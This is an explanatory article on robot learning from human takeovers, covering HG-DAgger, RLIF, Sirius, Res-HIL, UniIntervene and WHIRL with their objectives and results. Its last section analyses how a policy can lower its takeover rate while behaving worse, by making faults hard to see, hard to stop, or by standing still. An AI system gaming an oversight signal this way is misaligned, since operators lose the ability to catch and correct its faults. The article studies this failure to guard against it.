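# Robot policies that learn to avoid human takeovers instead of behaving well

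## How human takeovers are used to train robots

Learning from human takeovers is a family of methods for training robots. A person watches a robot do its task, takes control when something goes wrong, and then hands control back. Engineers use a recording of the session, including when the person stepped in, to improve the robot's behavior. The methods grew out of research on imitation learning, and engineers have applied them to self-driving cars and to robot arms that insert parts, make coffee or fold towels.

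Suppose a robot arm is loading glasses into a rack. Several times a second, a neural network receives a camera image and the arm's position and outputs a small movement. This learned mapping from what the robot senses to what it does is called its policy. An operator sits next to the arm with a 3D mouse, a knob that steers the gripper. The arm places six glasses without trouble, but it lowers the seventh too far to the left, and the foot of the glass is about to hit the edge of the rack. The operator grabs the knob, steers the glass up and then down into its slot, and lets go of the knob. This is a takeover, which many papers call an intervention. An episode is one attempt at placing one glass, from start to finish.

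The takeover rate can mean the share of episodes in which the operator steps in, or the share of time steps in which the operator is steering. If the operator steps in on two glasses out of ten, the rate is 20% of episodes. If each episode lasts thirty seconds and the operator steers for six seconds per takeover, the rate is only 4% of time steps.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes the operator's habits with a takeover rule, φ(s,a), which is the probability that the operator takes over when the robot does action a in state s. A state is the whole situation at one moment, including where the arm, the glass and the rack are. A lenient operator might have φ = 1 for lowering a glass onto the edge of the rack and φ = 0 for everything else, while a fussier one would also stop slow or crooked placements.

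Real people fit the formula only roughly. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks, and trained a strong reference policy for each task to judge the robot's actions. Compared with the best available action, the robot's choices looked about equally good at takeovers and at other times. People instead stepped in after progress had stalled or gone backwards for a while. So a takeover depends on recent history, which φ(s,a) leaves out. Pronovost and colleagues keep the simple formula for their theory and add complications such as reaction delay in their experiments.

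### Copying the operator's corrections

The most direct way for a robot to learn from a person is to copy them. In behavioral cloning, an engineer records demonstrations and trains the policy to predict the action the demonstrator took in each state. This often produces the prior policy, which the robot starts from before it learns from takeovers.

Behavioral cloning is known to compound errors. A skilled demonstrator never holds a glass at a bad tilt, so the recordings don't show how to recover from one. After a small error, the robot reaches states that the data do not cover, where it errs again. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a policy that errs with probability ε per step on the states the expert visits can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps of its own. With ε = 0.001 and T =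 100, that is up to 10 mistakes per episode, compared with 0.1 if errors did not lead to further errors.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The engineer first trains a policy on demonstrations, then runs it. For every state the policy reaches, the expert supplies the action they would have taken there. The engineer adds these labeled states to all the earlier data, retrains the policy on the whole set, and repeats the cycle. Because the policy's own behavior determines which states are added, the data come to include its mistakes and how to recover from them.

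With enough rounds, DAgger finds a policy whose cost exceeds the expert's by at most about uTε plus a constant, where ε is now the error on the states the learner visits. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. It is small for a crooked grip, so the bound grows in proportion to T, but for a shattered glass it can be as large as the rest of the episode, which removes the advantage over plain copying. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that the bound assumes the learner can reach low error on the states it visits, and that it guarantees nothing about performance with finite data.

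People are also bad at giving the labels that DAgger needs. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, point out that a thirty-second task at twenty control steps a second has 600 states to label, and for each one the person has to guess the right motion of an arm they are not moving. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, write that an expert whose steering has no effect on the car gets no feedback from it. If control switches back and forth between the expert and the learner, the car seems to respond late, and people overcorrect.

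HG-DAgger, short for human-gated DAgger, lets the person decide when to take over. The policy drives until the expert judges that the car has left the set of safe states and takes control. The expert drives back to safety without interruption, then returns control to the policy. Kelly and colleagues write this decision as a gate g, which equals 1 when the state is outside the expert's safe set and 0 otherwise. Only the steps with g = 1 become training data.

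The HG-DAgger experiments used a car that had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road, in simulation and with a real vehicle among simulated obstacles. In the real car, the expert took over by turning the steering wheel and gave control back by pressing a button. All the policies started from 10,000 demonstrated actions, then received about 2,000 more labels in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or behavioral cloning, as judged by collisions and departures from the road. It collected fewer labels than planned in its last round because the expert no longer had enough reasons to step in. A footnote limits the method to settings where the human can quickly identify and react to danger.

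The survey *No Free Checker* (2026) sorts takeover methods by who decides when a human takes over. In robot-gated methods, the robot decides. ThriftyDAgger, for instance, has the robot request help when a state is unfamiliar or likely to end in failure, within a budget for human effort. A period without takeovers then reflects only the software's estimate that it needed no help, whereas in a human-gated method it reflects a person's decision to leave the robot alone.

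### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a robot with rewards, so nobody has to show it the right action. The robot receives a number, the reward, after each action, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total over time. Later rewards count for less because each is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. The discounted total is called the return. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto define the value of a state as the expected return from that state onward under a given policy, and the value of an action as the expected return from taking that action and then following the policy.

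Suppose the reward is 1 when a glass lands in its slot and 0 at every other step, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. If the reward arrives two steps later, the return is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the arm's grip is poor and it drops the glass half the time, the value of going straight ahead is half of 0.81, or about 0.41. Regripping first takes one more step but always works, so its value is 0.9³, or about 0.73. Training will shift the policy toward regripping, although nobody demonstrated it.

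This approach suits operators who can tell when a robot is choosing poor actions but can't do the task well themselves, a possibility that *RLIF* (2023) points out. Recordings by Teegavarapu and colleagues support the concern about skill, since people's actions were worse during takeovers than in their ordinary demonstrations. A policy that copies such corrections repeats their flaws, but one that maximizes reward can improve on them if the reward measures how well the task is done.

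Supplying that reward on a real robot can take a lot of work. A vision system has to detect that a glass is standing in its slot, or a person has to mark each success by hand. But the software records a takeover automatically as soon as the operator touches the controls.

### The stretches without a takeover

HG-DAgger discards everything the robot does on its own, which is usually most of the recording. In the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, takeovers made up about 40,000 of some 200,000 recorded steps, so the robot was in control for roughly 80% of the data. The human share can be much higher. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that HIL-SERL, an established method that combines reinforcement learning with human corrections, had an average human intervention rate of 54% across five real tasks, and 77% for folding towels. But as a policy improves, the operator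 takes over less, and a method that learns only from corrections runs short of data.

If leaving the robot alone counts as a judgment, every second without a takeover is labeled without extra work, since the operator was watching anyway. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, criticize earlier methods for ignoring this signal. Mandlekar and colleagues had a more modest reason to keep the robot's own steps. When they trained without them, the policy could change so much between rounds that it made new mistakes, so they drew equal numbers of samples from the robot's stretches and the human's.

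Sirius, a system for training robot arms while they work, uses the timing of takeovers as a sign of how much the operator trusts the robot. In *Robot Learning on the Job*, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023) sort every recorded step into one of four classes: original demonstrations, human corrections, the robot's ordinary actions, and the robot's actions just before a takeover. Their operator took about two seconds to react, or about 15 robot actions, so they put the last 15 actions before each takeover in the fourth class and treat them as behavior the operator distrusted.

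The policy then learns to imitate the data, with each type of action weighted differently. Corrections make up half of the training distribution however rare they are, demonstrations keep their natural share, distrusted actions get no weight, and the robot's ordinary actions fill the remainder. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 steps with 200 demonstrations, 100 corrections, 50 distrusted actions and 650 ordinary actions, each correction gets a weight of 5, each demonstration 1, each distrusted action 0, and each ordinary action about 0.46. The policy therefore still learns to repeat the robot's ordinary actions, though each counts for less than a correction.

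After three rounds of deployment and retraining, Sirius had the highest success rate on two simulated and two real tasks, including inserting gears and packing coffee pods. It beat the previous best method by 8% in simulation and 27% on real hardware, and the share of steps under human control fell from round to round. Each task had a single operator, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, so the results may reflect one person's skill and tolerance for risk.

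Two features of Sirius made it fairly safe to rely on stretches without takeovers. The operator made sure every episode ended in success, so the ordinary robot actions all came from successful episodes. Sirius also trains the policy to copy actions and does not penalize it for takeovers. Its memory experiments suggest that the episodes with the fewest takeovers were the least useful. When storage ran out, discarding them was the only strategy that did as well as keeping everything.

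What a period without a takeover shows about the robot's behavior depends on why the operator did not intervene. The operator may think the robot is doing the right thing, or may have acted differently but not think the difference worth a takeover. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) models this tolerance by treating the absence of a takeover as a sign only that an action is "good enough". Descriptions of the same scheme can sound more favorable. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026), for example, calls the states without a takeover "good states", which training positively reinforces.

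People also hold back from taking over for other reasons. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) reports, from interviews and comments, that novices waited for obvious signs, such as a robot that had stopped moving, while experienced operators deliberately gave the robot more time. *Teaching is a Process* (2026) lists withholding as a signal that teachers use on purpose, to foster independence or to test what the robot has learned.

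Older work on teaching with rewards and punishments shows how much people can differ in when they give feedback. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, classified 227 online sessions in which people trained a virtual agent. In 125 sessions, the trainer mostly rewarded correct actions and did not respond to wrong ones, so silence suggested a mistake. In 6, the trainer mostly punished wrong actions and did not respond to correct ones, so silence suggested a correct action. The trainer usually responded to both in 93 sessions and to neither in 3. These proportions should not carry over to takeovers, because a robot's operator usually lacks a reward button, but the meaning of silence still depends on the person's habits.

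Researchers now also try to lower the takeover rate. Liu and colleagues designed Sirius to maximize task reward and minimize the expected number of steps under human control. They also measured whether the robot did the task. Lin and colleagues report human intervention alongside task success for every method they compare. Their own system lowers intervention to 0.77%, partly because automated controllers now make corrections that a person used to make.

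Other methods train the policy directly to reduce takeovers. In the simplest version, the reward is −1 when the operator takes over and 0 otherwise. An arm that puts every glass safely in the rack without help earns 0, the highest possible return, but so does an arm that does anything else the operator never interrupts.

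## Training objectives that reward the absence of takeovers

Takeovers are easy to record, which matters most for tasks whose success is hard to measure automatically. For example, a person can tell at a glance whether a cloth is fully unfolded, but writing a program to decide this from a camera image takes a lot of work.

*RLIF*, by a group at UC Berkeley, gives a stronger argument, which is that noticing a mistake often takes less skill than correcting it well. Its example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A policy that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment, but one that learns to avoid the takeover has to change what it did earlier, such as following too closely. It can find that change even though the driver never demonstrated it.

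Takeovers also signal a problem earlier than task failure does. A robot rewarded only for finishing the task may not learn that an attempt failed until it has dropped the object, but operators usually step in before that, closer to the cause of the problem. Operator time is expensive, so a robot that needs fewer takeovers is worth having for that reason alone.

These objectives assume that operators step in when the robot behaves badly and leave it alone when it behaves well. *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) states explicitly that people don't need to guide a robot that is executing a good policy, and that a takeover can therefore serve as a negative signal.

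### How RLIF works

Reinforcement learning via intervention feedback (RLIF) starts with a few demonstrations in a data buffer, all with a reward of 0. The robot then runs its current policy while the operator watches. If the operator takes over at step t, the software stores the robot's last move, at step t−1, with a reward of −1. Moves that did not lead to a takeover get 0. The operator can steer for a few steps, let go, and take over again later in the same episode. Every step goes into the buffer, including the operator's, and the policy trains on all of it before the next round.

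RLIF applies the same penalty at the moment of each takeover, whether the operator then makes a slight correction or steers for a long time. The total penalty therefore depends on the number of takeovers, not on the share of time steps under human control.

The learning algorithm has to be off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions chosen by a person or an older version of the policy. RLIF uses an existing off-policy algorithm, RLPD, and changes only the reward labels.

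The discount factor determines how much each penalty lowers the value of earlier actions. RLIF uses γ = 0.99, so an action taken ten steps before the penalized one receives 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, of the penalty. The Berkeley group's robot received ten commands a second, so ten steps took one second. If an arm lowers a glass too far to the left and the operator grabs the knob, the value of both the lowering motion and the approach that brought the arm there drops. Training then favors approaches after which nobody stepped in.

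### The operator model and the guarantee

To show when this produces a good policy, the Berkeley group need a model of the operator. Their operator compares the robot's action with the one they would have taken themselves, and judges both with a value function Q_ref, which estimates how well the task will go after each action. In the notation of the takeover rule,

φ(s,a) = β if Q_ref(s, operator's action) > Q_ref(s,a) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise.

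δ is the operator's tolerance, the largest gap in value they accept without taking over. In the glass example from the previous section, regripping had a value of about 0.73 and going straight ahead about 0.41, so an operator who would regrip sees a gap of 0.32 when the robot goes straight ahead. If δ is 0.1, the operator takes over with probability β, which was set near 0.95 in the experiments. If δ is 0.4, the gap is within the tolerance, and the operator takes over only by mistake, with probability 0.05.

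The model separates the operator's judgment from their skill at steering. It represents their judgment with Q_ref, the Q-function of a reference policy that may be much better than the policy they follow when steering. This expresses mathematically the claim that people can spot errors they could not fix.

With this operator, *RLIF* bounds how far the learned policy can fall short of the best possible one:

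lost performance ≤ min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε/(1 − γ).

V* is the return of the best policy, V_ref is the return of the reference policy, and V_exp is the return of the policy the operator steers with. The first term is the gap between V* and the larger of V_ref and V_exp, so an operator who steers poorly but judges well does not increase it. The second term is the loss that the operator's tolerance allows. The learned policy departs from the operator's choice on some share of steps and from the reference policy's choice on some share, and ε is the larger of the two. On those steps the policy can lose up to δ without making a takeover likely. Summed over the discounted future, this loss is δε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = δε/(1 − γ).

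With γ = 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies by 100, so the term is 0.2 if δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.2. A loss of 0.2 is trivial for a walking robot that can receive a reward of up to 1 at every step, and so up to 100 in total. But a robot that receives a reward of 1 only once, for getting the glass into its slot, can never have a return above 1, so the same loss is a fifth of its maximum return. If δ rises to 0.05, the term reaches 1 and the bound allows complete failure. On long tasks with a single reward, the guarantee is useful only if the operator objects to very small mistakes.

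The same proof gives V* − V_exp for DAgger in place of the minimum, because DAgger learns only from the operator's own actions. The Berkeley group concludes that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger. This conclusion compares upper bounds on the loss, and ε can be larger in RLIF's bound because it is the larger of two disagreement rates. The experiments are better evidence of how the two methods compare.

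The proof depends on the assumption that the operator model holds in every state, with β above 0.5. A poor action then brings an average penalty of β and an acceptable one brings 1 − β, so the robot best avoids penalties by choosing an acceptable action in every state. The proof also assumes that the operator's policy and the reference policy both maximize the takeover reward. The theorem therefore assumes the link between avoiding takeovers and behaving well. In the limiting case where β = 1 and δ is small, the operator's takeover rule is informative, meaning it is strict enough that the policies it never stops are also good at the task. The assumption fails when operators let a whole class of bad actions pass, and under weak takeover rules RLIF can learn to avoid takeovers without doing the task.

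### RLIF in simulation and on a robot

The simulated tests used a robotic hand that turns a pen to a target orientation (Adroit pen) and two legged robots, Walker2d and Hopper. The Berkeley group built artificial operators at several skill levels, which took over according to the value-based rule above in one condition and at random moments in the other. The table gives averages over three skill levels. The pen score is the percentage of successes, and on the other two tasks 100 corresponds to a reference expert.

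| Task | RLIF, value-based takeovers | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger | Behavioral cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adroit pen | 77.8 | 35.1 | 54.0 | 54.1 |
| Walker2d | 103.8 | 67.1 | 36.8 | 44.5 |
| Hopper | 108.5 | 90.9 | 48.7 | 64.8 |

Informatively timed takeovers more than doubled the score on the pen task. RLIF's advantage over copying the operator was largest when the operator was bad at the task. With an operator that scored about 10% on the pen task, RLIF reached 64%, while HG-DAgger, which copies the operator, reached 29%.

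The operator's judgment mattered even more than these averages suggest. In a separate test on Walker2d, the Berkeley group varied the value function that decided when to take over. An operator with a skill of about 20 and an accurate value function produced a policy that scored 103. An operator with a skill of about 110 but a value function learned from poor data produced one that averaged 79, with a standard deviation of 50 across runs. This fits the argument for RLIF, but it also means that a skilled operator who misjudges when to take over provides a poor training signal.

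The Hopper result is odd because RLIF scored 90.9 with random takeovers, well above both imitation methods, even though random takeovers carry no information about which of the robot's actions were bad. Some of that success must come from something other than the operator's judgment, perhaps partly from the starting data. The buffer began with 50 expert trajectories, all labeled 0, the highest reward available, so training may have pulled the policy toward expert behavior whatever the operator did. On the pen task, which began with as many expert trajectories, RLIF scored only 35.1 with random takeovers, so any such effect depends on the task. Either way, a good final policy does not prove that the policy learned from the takeover signal, and a run with random takeovers is a useful control.

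The value-based operators were also more consistent than people. They compared the robot's action with their own at every step, whereas the people in the recordings by Teegavarapu and colleagues responded mainly when progress stalled.

Tests with a person therefore matter, and the Berkeley group ran two on a real arm. In the first, the arm used camera images to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimeters. In the second, it hooked a piece of cloth and pulled it open. Training began from five imperfect demonstrations, episodes lasted at most five seconds, and the operator took over with a 3D mouse. The arm inserted the peg in 100% of trials after six rounds, which took 20 minutes including resets, and unfolded the cloth in 95% of trials after seven rounds.

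Each rate comes from 20 trials. A robot that failed one time in seven would still succeed in all 20 about 5% of the time. The conditions also suited the method. The attempts were short, a person could see whether the peg was going in, and the operator stepped in whenever the policy seemed to be doing poorly, rather than only to prevent damage.

### Takeover penalties beside a task reward

Most other methods in this family combine takeovers with some measure of task performance. An early example is *Learning to Drive in a Day*, which the self-driving company Wayve published in 2018. Its car learned to follow a lane from a reward for the distance it covered before the safety driver took control. A takeover ended the run and so limited the reward, but the car also earned nothing by staying parked.

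In simulated driving, Wu and colleagues kept an ordinary task reward and subtracted a penalty on the first step of each takeover:

new reward = task reward − 10 on the first step of a takeover.

The reward function did not penalize the steps after a takeover began, since a person was by then in control and the robot could not be at fault. The car received a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 10 for a collision. A takeover carried the same penalty as the crash it prevented, although the car could still go on to reach the goal afterward. On a left turn across traffic, the car also lost reward at every step in proportion to how far its speed was from 5 meters per second. In the comparisons, a model trained to imitate a human driver performed the takeovers, with the same trigger conditions for every method.

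A much smaller penalty appears in work by Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*. Their robot starts from a prior policy trained on 20 demonstrations, which then stays fixed. A second network learns a correction that the robot adds to each of the prior policy's actions, an arrangement known as residual learning. The reward for each of the last few robot actions before a takeover becomes

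new reward = task reward − λρⁱ,

where i is 0 for the last action before the takeover, 1 for the one before it, and so on. With λ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.6, the last three actions lose 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018, and earlier ones lose nothing. The penalty fades because an earlier action is less likely to have caused the takeover. Only the first two takeovers in an episode count.

The cap keeps the total penalty below 0.2 per episode, compared with rewards of 10 for success and −2 for failure. Because later rewards count for less (γ = 0.97), reaching success one step sooner can be worth about 0.3. The penalty is therefore too small to make the robot give up a success to avoid a takeover.

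The penalty still sped up learning. On the easier of two peg tasks, the full method reached 100% success in 8 minutes. Without the penalty, the robot had reached 92% when training stopped at 30 minutes, and the operator had to intervene throughout. A task reward arrives only at the end of an attempt, so even a weak signal partway through can help the robot find its mistakes. Copying the operator's corrections mattered more, though. When Iavorskaia and colleagues kept the penalty but removed the copying, success fell to 20%. They ran these comparisons only on the easier task.

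UniIntervene, a relative of the UniIntervene++ system mentioned earlier, has a takeover cost in its stated objective. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, write the aim as maximizing the expected value of

Σ (γᵗrₜ − λyₜ),

where rₜ is the task reward and yₜ is 1 if a human takeover occurs at step t and 0 otherwise. They give no value for λ, however, and the training loop they publish contains no step that subtracts it. What lowers the takeover rate in practice is a learned module that intervenes in the operator's place. It estimates how close the robot is to finishing, and when that estimate stops rising for a while, it picks a promising state from earlier recordings and steers the robot toward it.

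Across five real tasks, Deng and colleagues measured an average success rate of 88%, compared with 81% for HIL-SERL. The share of training steps under human control fell from 34.3% to 14.6%, partly because software made some of the corrections, as with UniIntervene++. If software frees a policy each time it gets stuck, the human takeover rate can be low even though the policy still gets stuck often, so that rate alone is a poor measure of what the policy has learned.

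### Steering away from predicted takeovers

A robot can also learn to predict takeovers and avoid the situations where it expects them. According to *RLIF*, LAND, a navigation system from 2020, learned to predict the states in which a user would stop the robot and then avoided those states.

WHIRL, introduced in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), applies the idea to a robotic hand with 16 joints on an arm. The operator takes over with a foot pedal, then moves the arm with a 3D mouse and the hand with a sensor glove. The pedal also labels every step as human or autonomous. Like Res-HIL, WHIRL adds a learned correction to a fixed prior policy, which comes from 15 to 30 demonstrations per task.

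WHIRL trains a world model alongside the policy. Given an action, this network predicts the next state, the chance of receiving the task reward, the chance that the episode ends, and the chance p that the operator will be in control at the next step. WHIRL trains the last prediction on the pedal labels. It also uses five copies of the next-state predictor, whose disagreement u measures how unfamiliar the situation is.

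The policy has two sources of guidance. One is a conventional estimate of long-term return, the critic, which learns from the task reward. The other is a one-step score for each action:

J = r − 1.0·d − 0.4·p − 1.0·u,

where r is the predicted reward and d the predicted chance that the episode ends. The score enters the policy's objective with a weight of 0.4, and that weight shrinks when u is high, because the predictions are then unreliable.

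If two grasps differ only in the probability that the operator then takes over, 0.6 for the first and 0.1 for the second, the first scores 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 points lower. Success is worth 10 points, so raising the first grasp's chance of immediate success by 2 percentage points would cancel the difference. The takeover term has more influence on J in most steps of a task, where immediate success is out of reach.

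Yin and colleagues keep p out of the reward because it predicts what an operator does, and operators act out of habit, limited attention and their understanding of the task as well as in response to real danger. A penalty in the reward would spread backwards through the critic's estimates, as in RLIF, and could teach the robot to avoid harmless states that tend to come before a takeover. Because p enters only the policy's one-step score, errors in the prediction cannot distort the estimate of how well the task will go. The policy can still move away from the best behavior, since it trades task value against predicted takeovers as long as the weight on p is above zero.

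The experiments compared four versions of the robot, each building on the one before: the fixed prior policy, residual learning without an operator, residual learning with takeovers, and WHIRL. The figures are successes out of total trials.

| Task | Prior policy | Residual learning, no operator | Residual learning with takeovers | WHIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 20/30 | 25/30 | 25/30 | 30/30 |
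| Pick up a LEGO object | 19/30 | 24/30 | 23/30 | 29/30 |
| Pick and place | 13/30 | 19/30 | 18/30 | 27/30 |
| Pull a drawer open | 11/20 | 14/20 | 15/20 | 19/20 |
| Open a drawer, put an object in, close it | 7/20 | 13/20 | 12/20 | 17/20 |

WHIRL beat residual learning with takeovers by 17 to 30 percentage points. Adding an operator without the world model changed the results by at most one trial per task. One-sided tests of WHIRL's advantage gave p-values of 0.026, 0.026 and 0.008 on the three picking tasks, 0.091 on the drawer and 0.078 on the long task. Yin and colleagues did not correct for running five tests. A simple correction would lower the usual significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.01, and only the pick and place result would still be significant.

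The takeover rate also fell. On the drawer task, humans controlled 11.3% of steps under residual learning with takeovers and 1.8% under WHIRL, averaged over the last five episodes. This 84% reduction was the largest among the five tasks. On the picking tasks, both methods reached zero, but WHIRL did so sooner.

To isolate the effect of predicting takeovers, Yin and colleagues set that prediction's weight to zero on two of the tasks and kept the rest of the world model. The takeover rate then took longer to fall, and longer still when they removed the whole world model. They reported only takeovers for this comparison, so it does not show how much of the gain in success came from predicting takeovers.

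Yin and colleagues trained each method once on each task. A single operator supervised every run and knew which method was active. They tried to limit the operator's influence with a fixed takeover rule. The operator pressed the pedal only when the robot was about to leave its workspace, had dropped the object, or had visibly lost its grip, and released the pedal once the danger had passed. They note that the predictor might need recalibration for a more or less cautious operator.

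Under the rule, a hand that hovered over the cube without touching it would have broken neither condition, so the operator would not have taken over and the failure would not have raised the takeover rate. The success rates rule out this happening on a large scale. Yin and colleagues measured success with the pedal disabled and the operator present only for an emergency stop, and they counted running out of time as a failure. They argue that WHIRL did not lower its takeover rate by giving up, because success rose at the same time.

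### Takeovers alone or with a task reward

These objectives differ in the case of the hovering hand. The table lists the reward each would assign to a robot that does nothing and that nobody stops.

| Method | Task reward | Takeover term | Payment for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RLIF* | None | −1 on the action before a takeover | 0, the maximum |
| Wu and colleagues, left turn | 10 for the goal, −10 for a collision, and a loss for the wrong speed | −10 on the first step of a takeover | −5 per step |
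| Iavorskaia and colleagues | 10 for success, −2 for failure | At most about −0.2 per episode | −2 once the attempt fails |
| Deng and colleagues | Positive for success | −λ per step with a takeover, λ unstated | Less than success pays |
| Yin and colleagues | 10 for success, −0.01 for other steps | None in the reward, up to −0.4 in the policy's one-step score | −0.01 per step |

RLIF and HACO, a driving method that assumes an expert supervisor, both learn from takeovers without a task reward. Methods of this kind penalize idling only if the operator takes over in response. The operator in the peg experiment probably did, since a robot that holds the peg above its hole is visibly doing poorly. But if the operator followed a rule like the one in the WHIRL experiments, which covers only dropped objects and workspace limits, an objective based only on takeovers would give the robot no reason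 to pick anything up.

A task reward removes that gap, but it requires building the success detector that takeovers were supposed to replace. The detector can have gaps too. In one of Iavorskaia and colleagues' tasks, the arm had to insert a lid into an opening one edge first, because forcing it could damage the parts. By the end of training with a task reward, HIL-SERL got the lid in every time, but in 16% of the trials it broke the prescribed order and pushed the lid straight through.

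## How the takeover rate can fall while behavior gets worse

The takeover rate is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that engineers optimize in place of their real goal, which here is a robot that does its task without faults. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls a proxy misspecified when it ranks outcomes differently than the true objective does.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once someone optimizes it. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Among robots that were not trained to avoid takeovers, those with fewer takeovers may usually work better, but this pattern may not hold once robots are trained to avoid takeovers.

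### From a fault to a takeover

Suppose an arm scrapes a glass against the rack. For this to end in a takeover, the operator has to see the scrape, think it matters, and then grab the knob. The chance of a takeover in an episode is therefore roughly a product of four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

P(takeover) = P(fault) × P(operator notices) × P(operator judges it worth stopping) × P(operator acts).

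A fault here means anything the robot should have done differently, including leaving the task undone. Only a drop in the first factor means the robot is behaving better. The other three depend partly on the robot and partly on the operator, who may be distracted, tolerant, or reluctant to step in because taking over could break the glass. For example, if the gripper blocks the operator's view of the scrape, the second factor falls even though the glass is still scratched.

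An experiment in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* separates the operator's influence on takeovers from the robot's. Twenty-seven people supervised a simulated robot exploring tunnels in four scenarios. The robot's runs were recordings, so everyone saw identical behavior until they stepped in. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced operators, though only five participants counted as experienced. The study measured the timing of takeovers, but an operator who waits longer will also record fewer of them whenever the robot frees itself in the meantime.

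The same operator can also change over time. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that disengagements, the self-driving industry's term for switching off a car's autonomous mode, may become rarer as drivers come to trust a car, even if the car has not changed.

### Four policies compared

The numbers in this example are invented. Four policies load glasses into a rack, and each episode contains at most one fault. The operator takes over only after a fault, and a takeover always corrects it.

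| Policy | Episodes with a fault | Noticed | Judged worth stopping | Acted on | Takeover rate (episodes) | Episodes with an uncorrected fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 7.3% | 2.7% |
| Hard-to-see faults | 30% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.4% | 27.6% |
| Hard-to-stop faults | 30% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.9% | 25.1% |
| Standing still | 100% | 0.9 | 0 | – | 0% | 100% |

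The careful policy's takeover rate is 0.10 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 7.3%. The policy that stands still never places a glass, so it has a fault in every episode. But this operator is told to step in only when a glass is in danger, so that policy's takeover rate is 0%.

The careful policy has the most takeovers but by far the fewest uncorrected faults. Over 1,000 episodes, the operator intervenes 73 times and misses or tolerates 27 faults. For the policy with hard-to-see faults, the operator intervenes only 24 times and leaves 276 faults uncorrected. That policy could have faults in 90% of its episodes and still have a takeover rate no higher than the careful policy's.

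If the only reward is −1 per takeover, the careful policy would average −0.073 per episode before discounting, and the policy that stands still would average 0.

A separate measure of success would expose the problem, provided someone inspects the glasses. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) recommends tracking the takeover rate, which it defines as a share of time steps, alongside the success rate achieved with human help. In the example, that success rate is 97.3% for the careful policy, 72.4% for the one with hard-to-see faults and 0% for the one that stands still. But if the operator who missed the scrapes also marks the successes, attempts with hard-to-see faults will be counted as successes.

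Real operators also take over when nothing is wrong. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites a finding that test drivers started 80% of disengagements, either because a maneuver made them uncomfortable or as a precaution because they didn't trust the car enough. If the operator in the example also took over in 5% of faultless episodes, the careful policy's takeover rate would rise by 4.5 percentage points to 11.8%. Smoother motions might prevent most of those extra takeovers and save the operator work, but the policy would have just as many faults as before.

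### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimization can break the link between a measure and a goal. All four can affect takeover rates.

In the regressional variant, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a good score also selects for favorable noise. Suppose a team trains ten policies that are all exactly as good as the careful one and tests each for 100 episodes. The lowest of the ten measured takeover rates will typically be 3 or 4%, although every policy has a true rate of 7.3%. Choosing the policy with the lowest rate does no harm here, but it makes that policy's takeover rate look about half its true value. If the policies have different operators, the choice also favors the policy with the most lenient operator.

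The extremal variant occurs when optimization leads to situations unlike those in which people observed the link between fewer takeovers and fewer faults. That link may well hold among policies that all try to place glasses, but it fails completely for a policy that stands still. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that this variant is harder to anticipate than the regressional one because behavior changes sharply as optimization gets stronger.

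Causal failures come from the actions of whoever is using the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades, which raises the scores without teaching the students more. A company may do something similar by accident if it asks each operator to watch five robots instead of one. The operators notice less, so the takeover rate falls even though the robots behave as they did before.

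The adversarial variant involves a second party with its own goals. One form is the cobra effect, in which an incentive tied to a measure leads someone to change a cause of that measure that its designers overlooked. The name comes from a supposed episode in colonial India, where the British authorities paid for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect the reward. A policy trained on takeovers fits the same pattern, with the takeover penalty as the incentive and the visibility of faults as the overlooked cause.

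Companies, like robot policies, can respond to an incentive to reduce takeovers. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that treating disengagements per mile as a sign of safety encourages companies to improve that number instead of safety. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) points out that safety drivers' preferences about when to take over can also make miles per disengagement rise while miles per collision fall, or the reverse.

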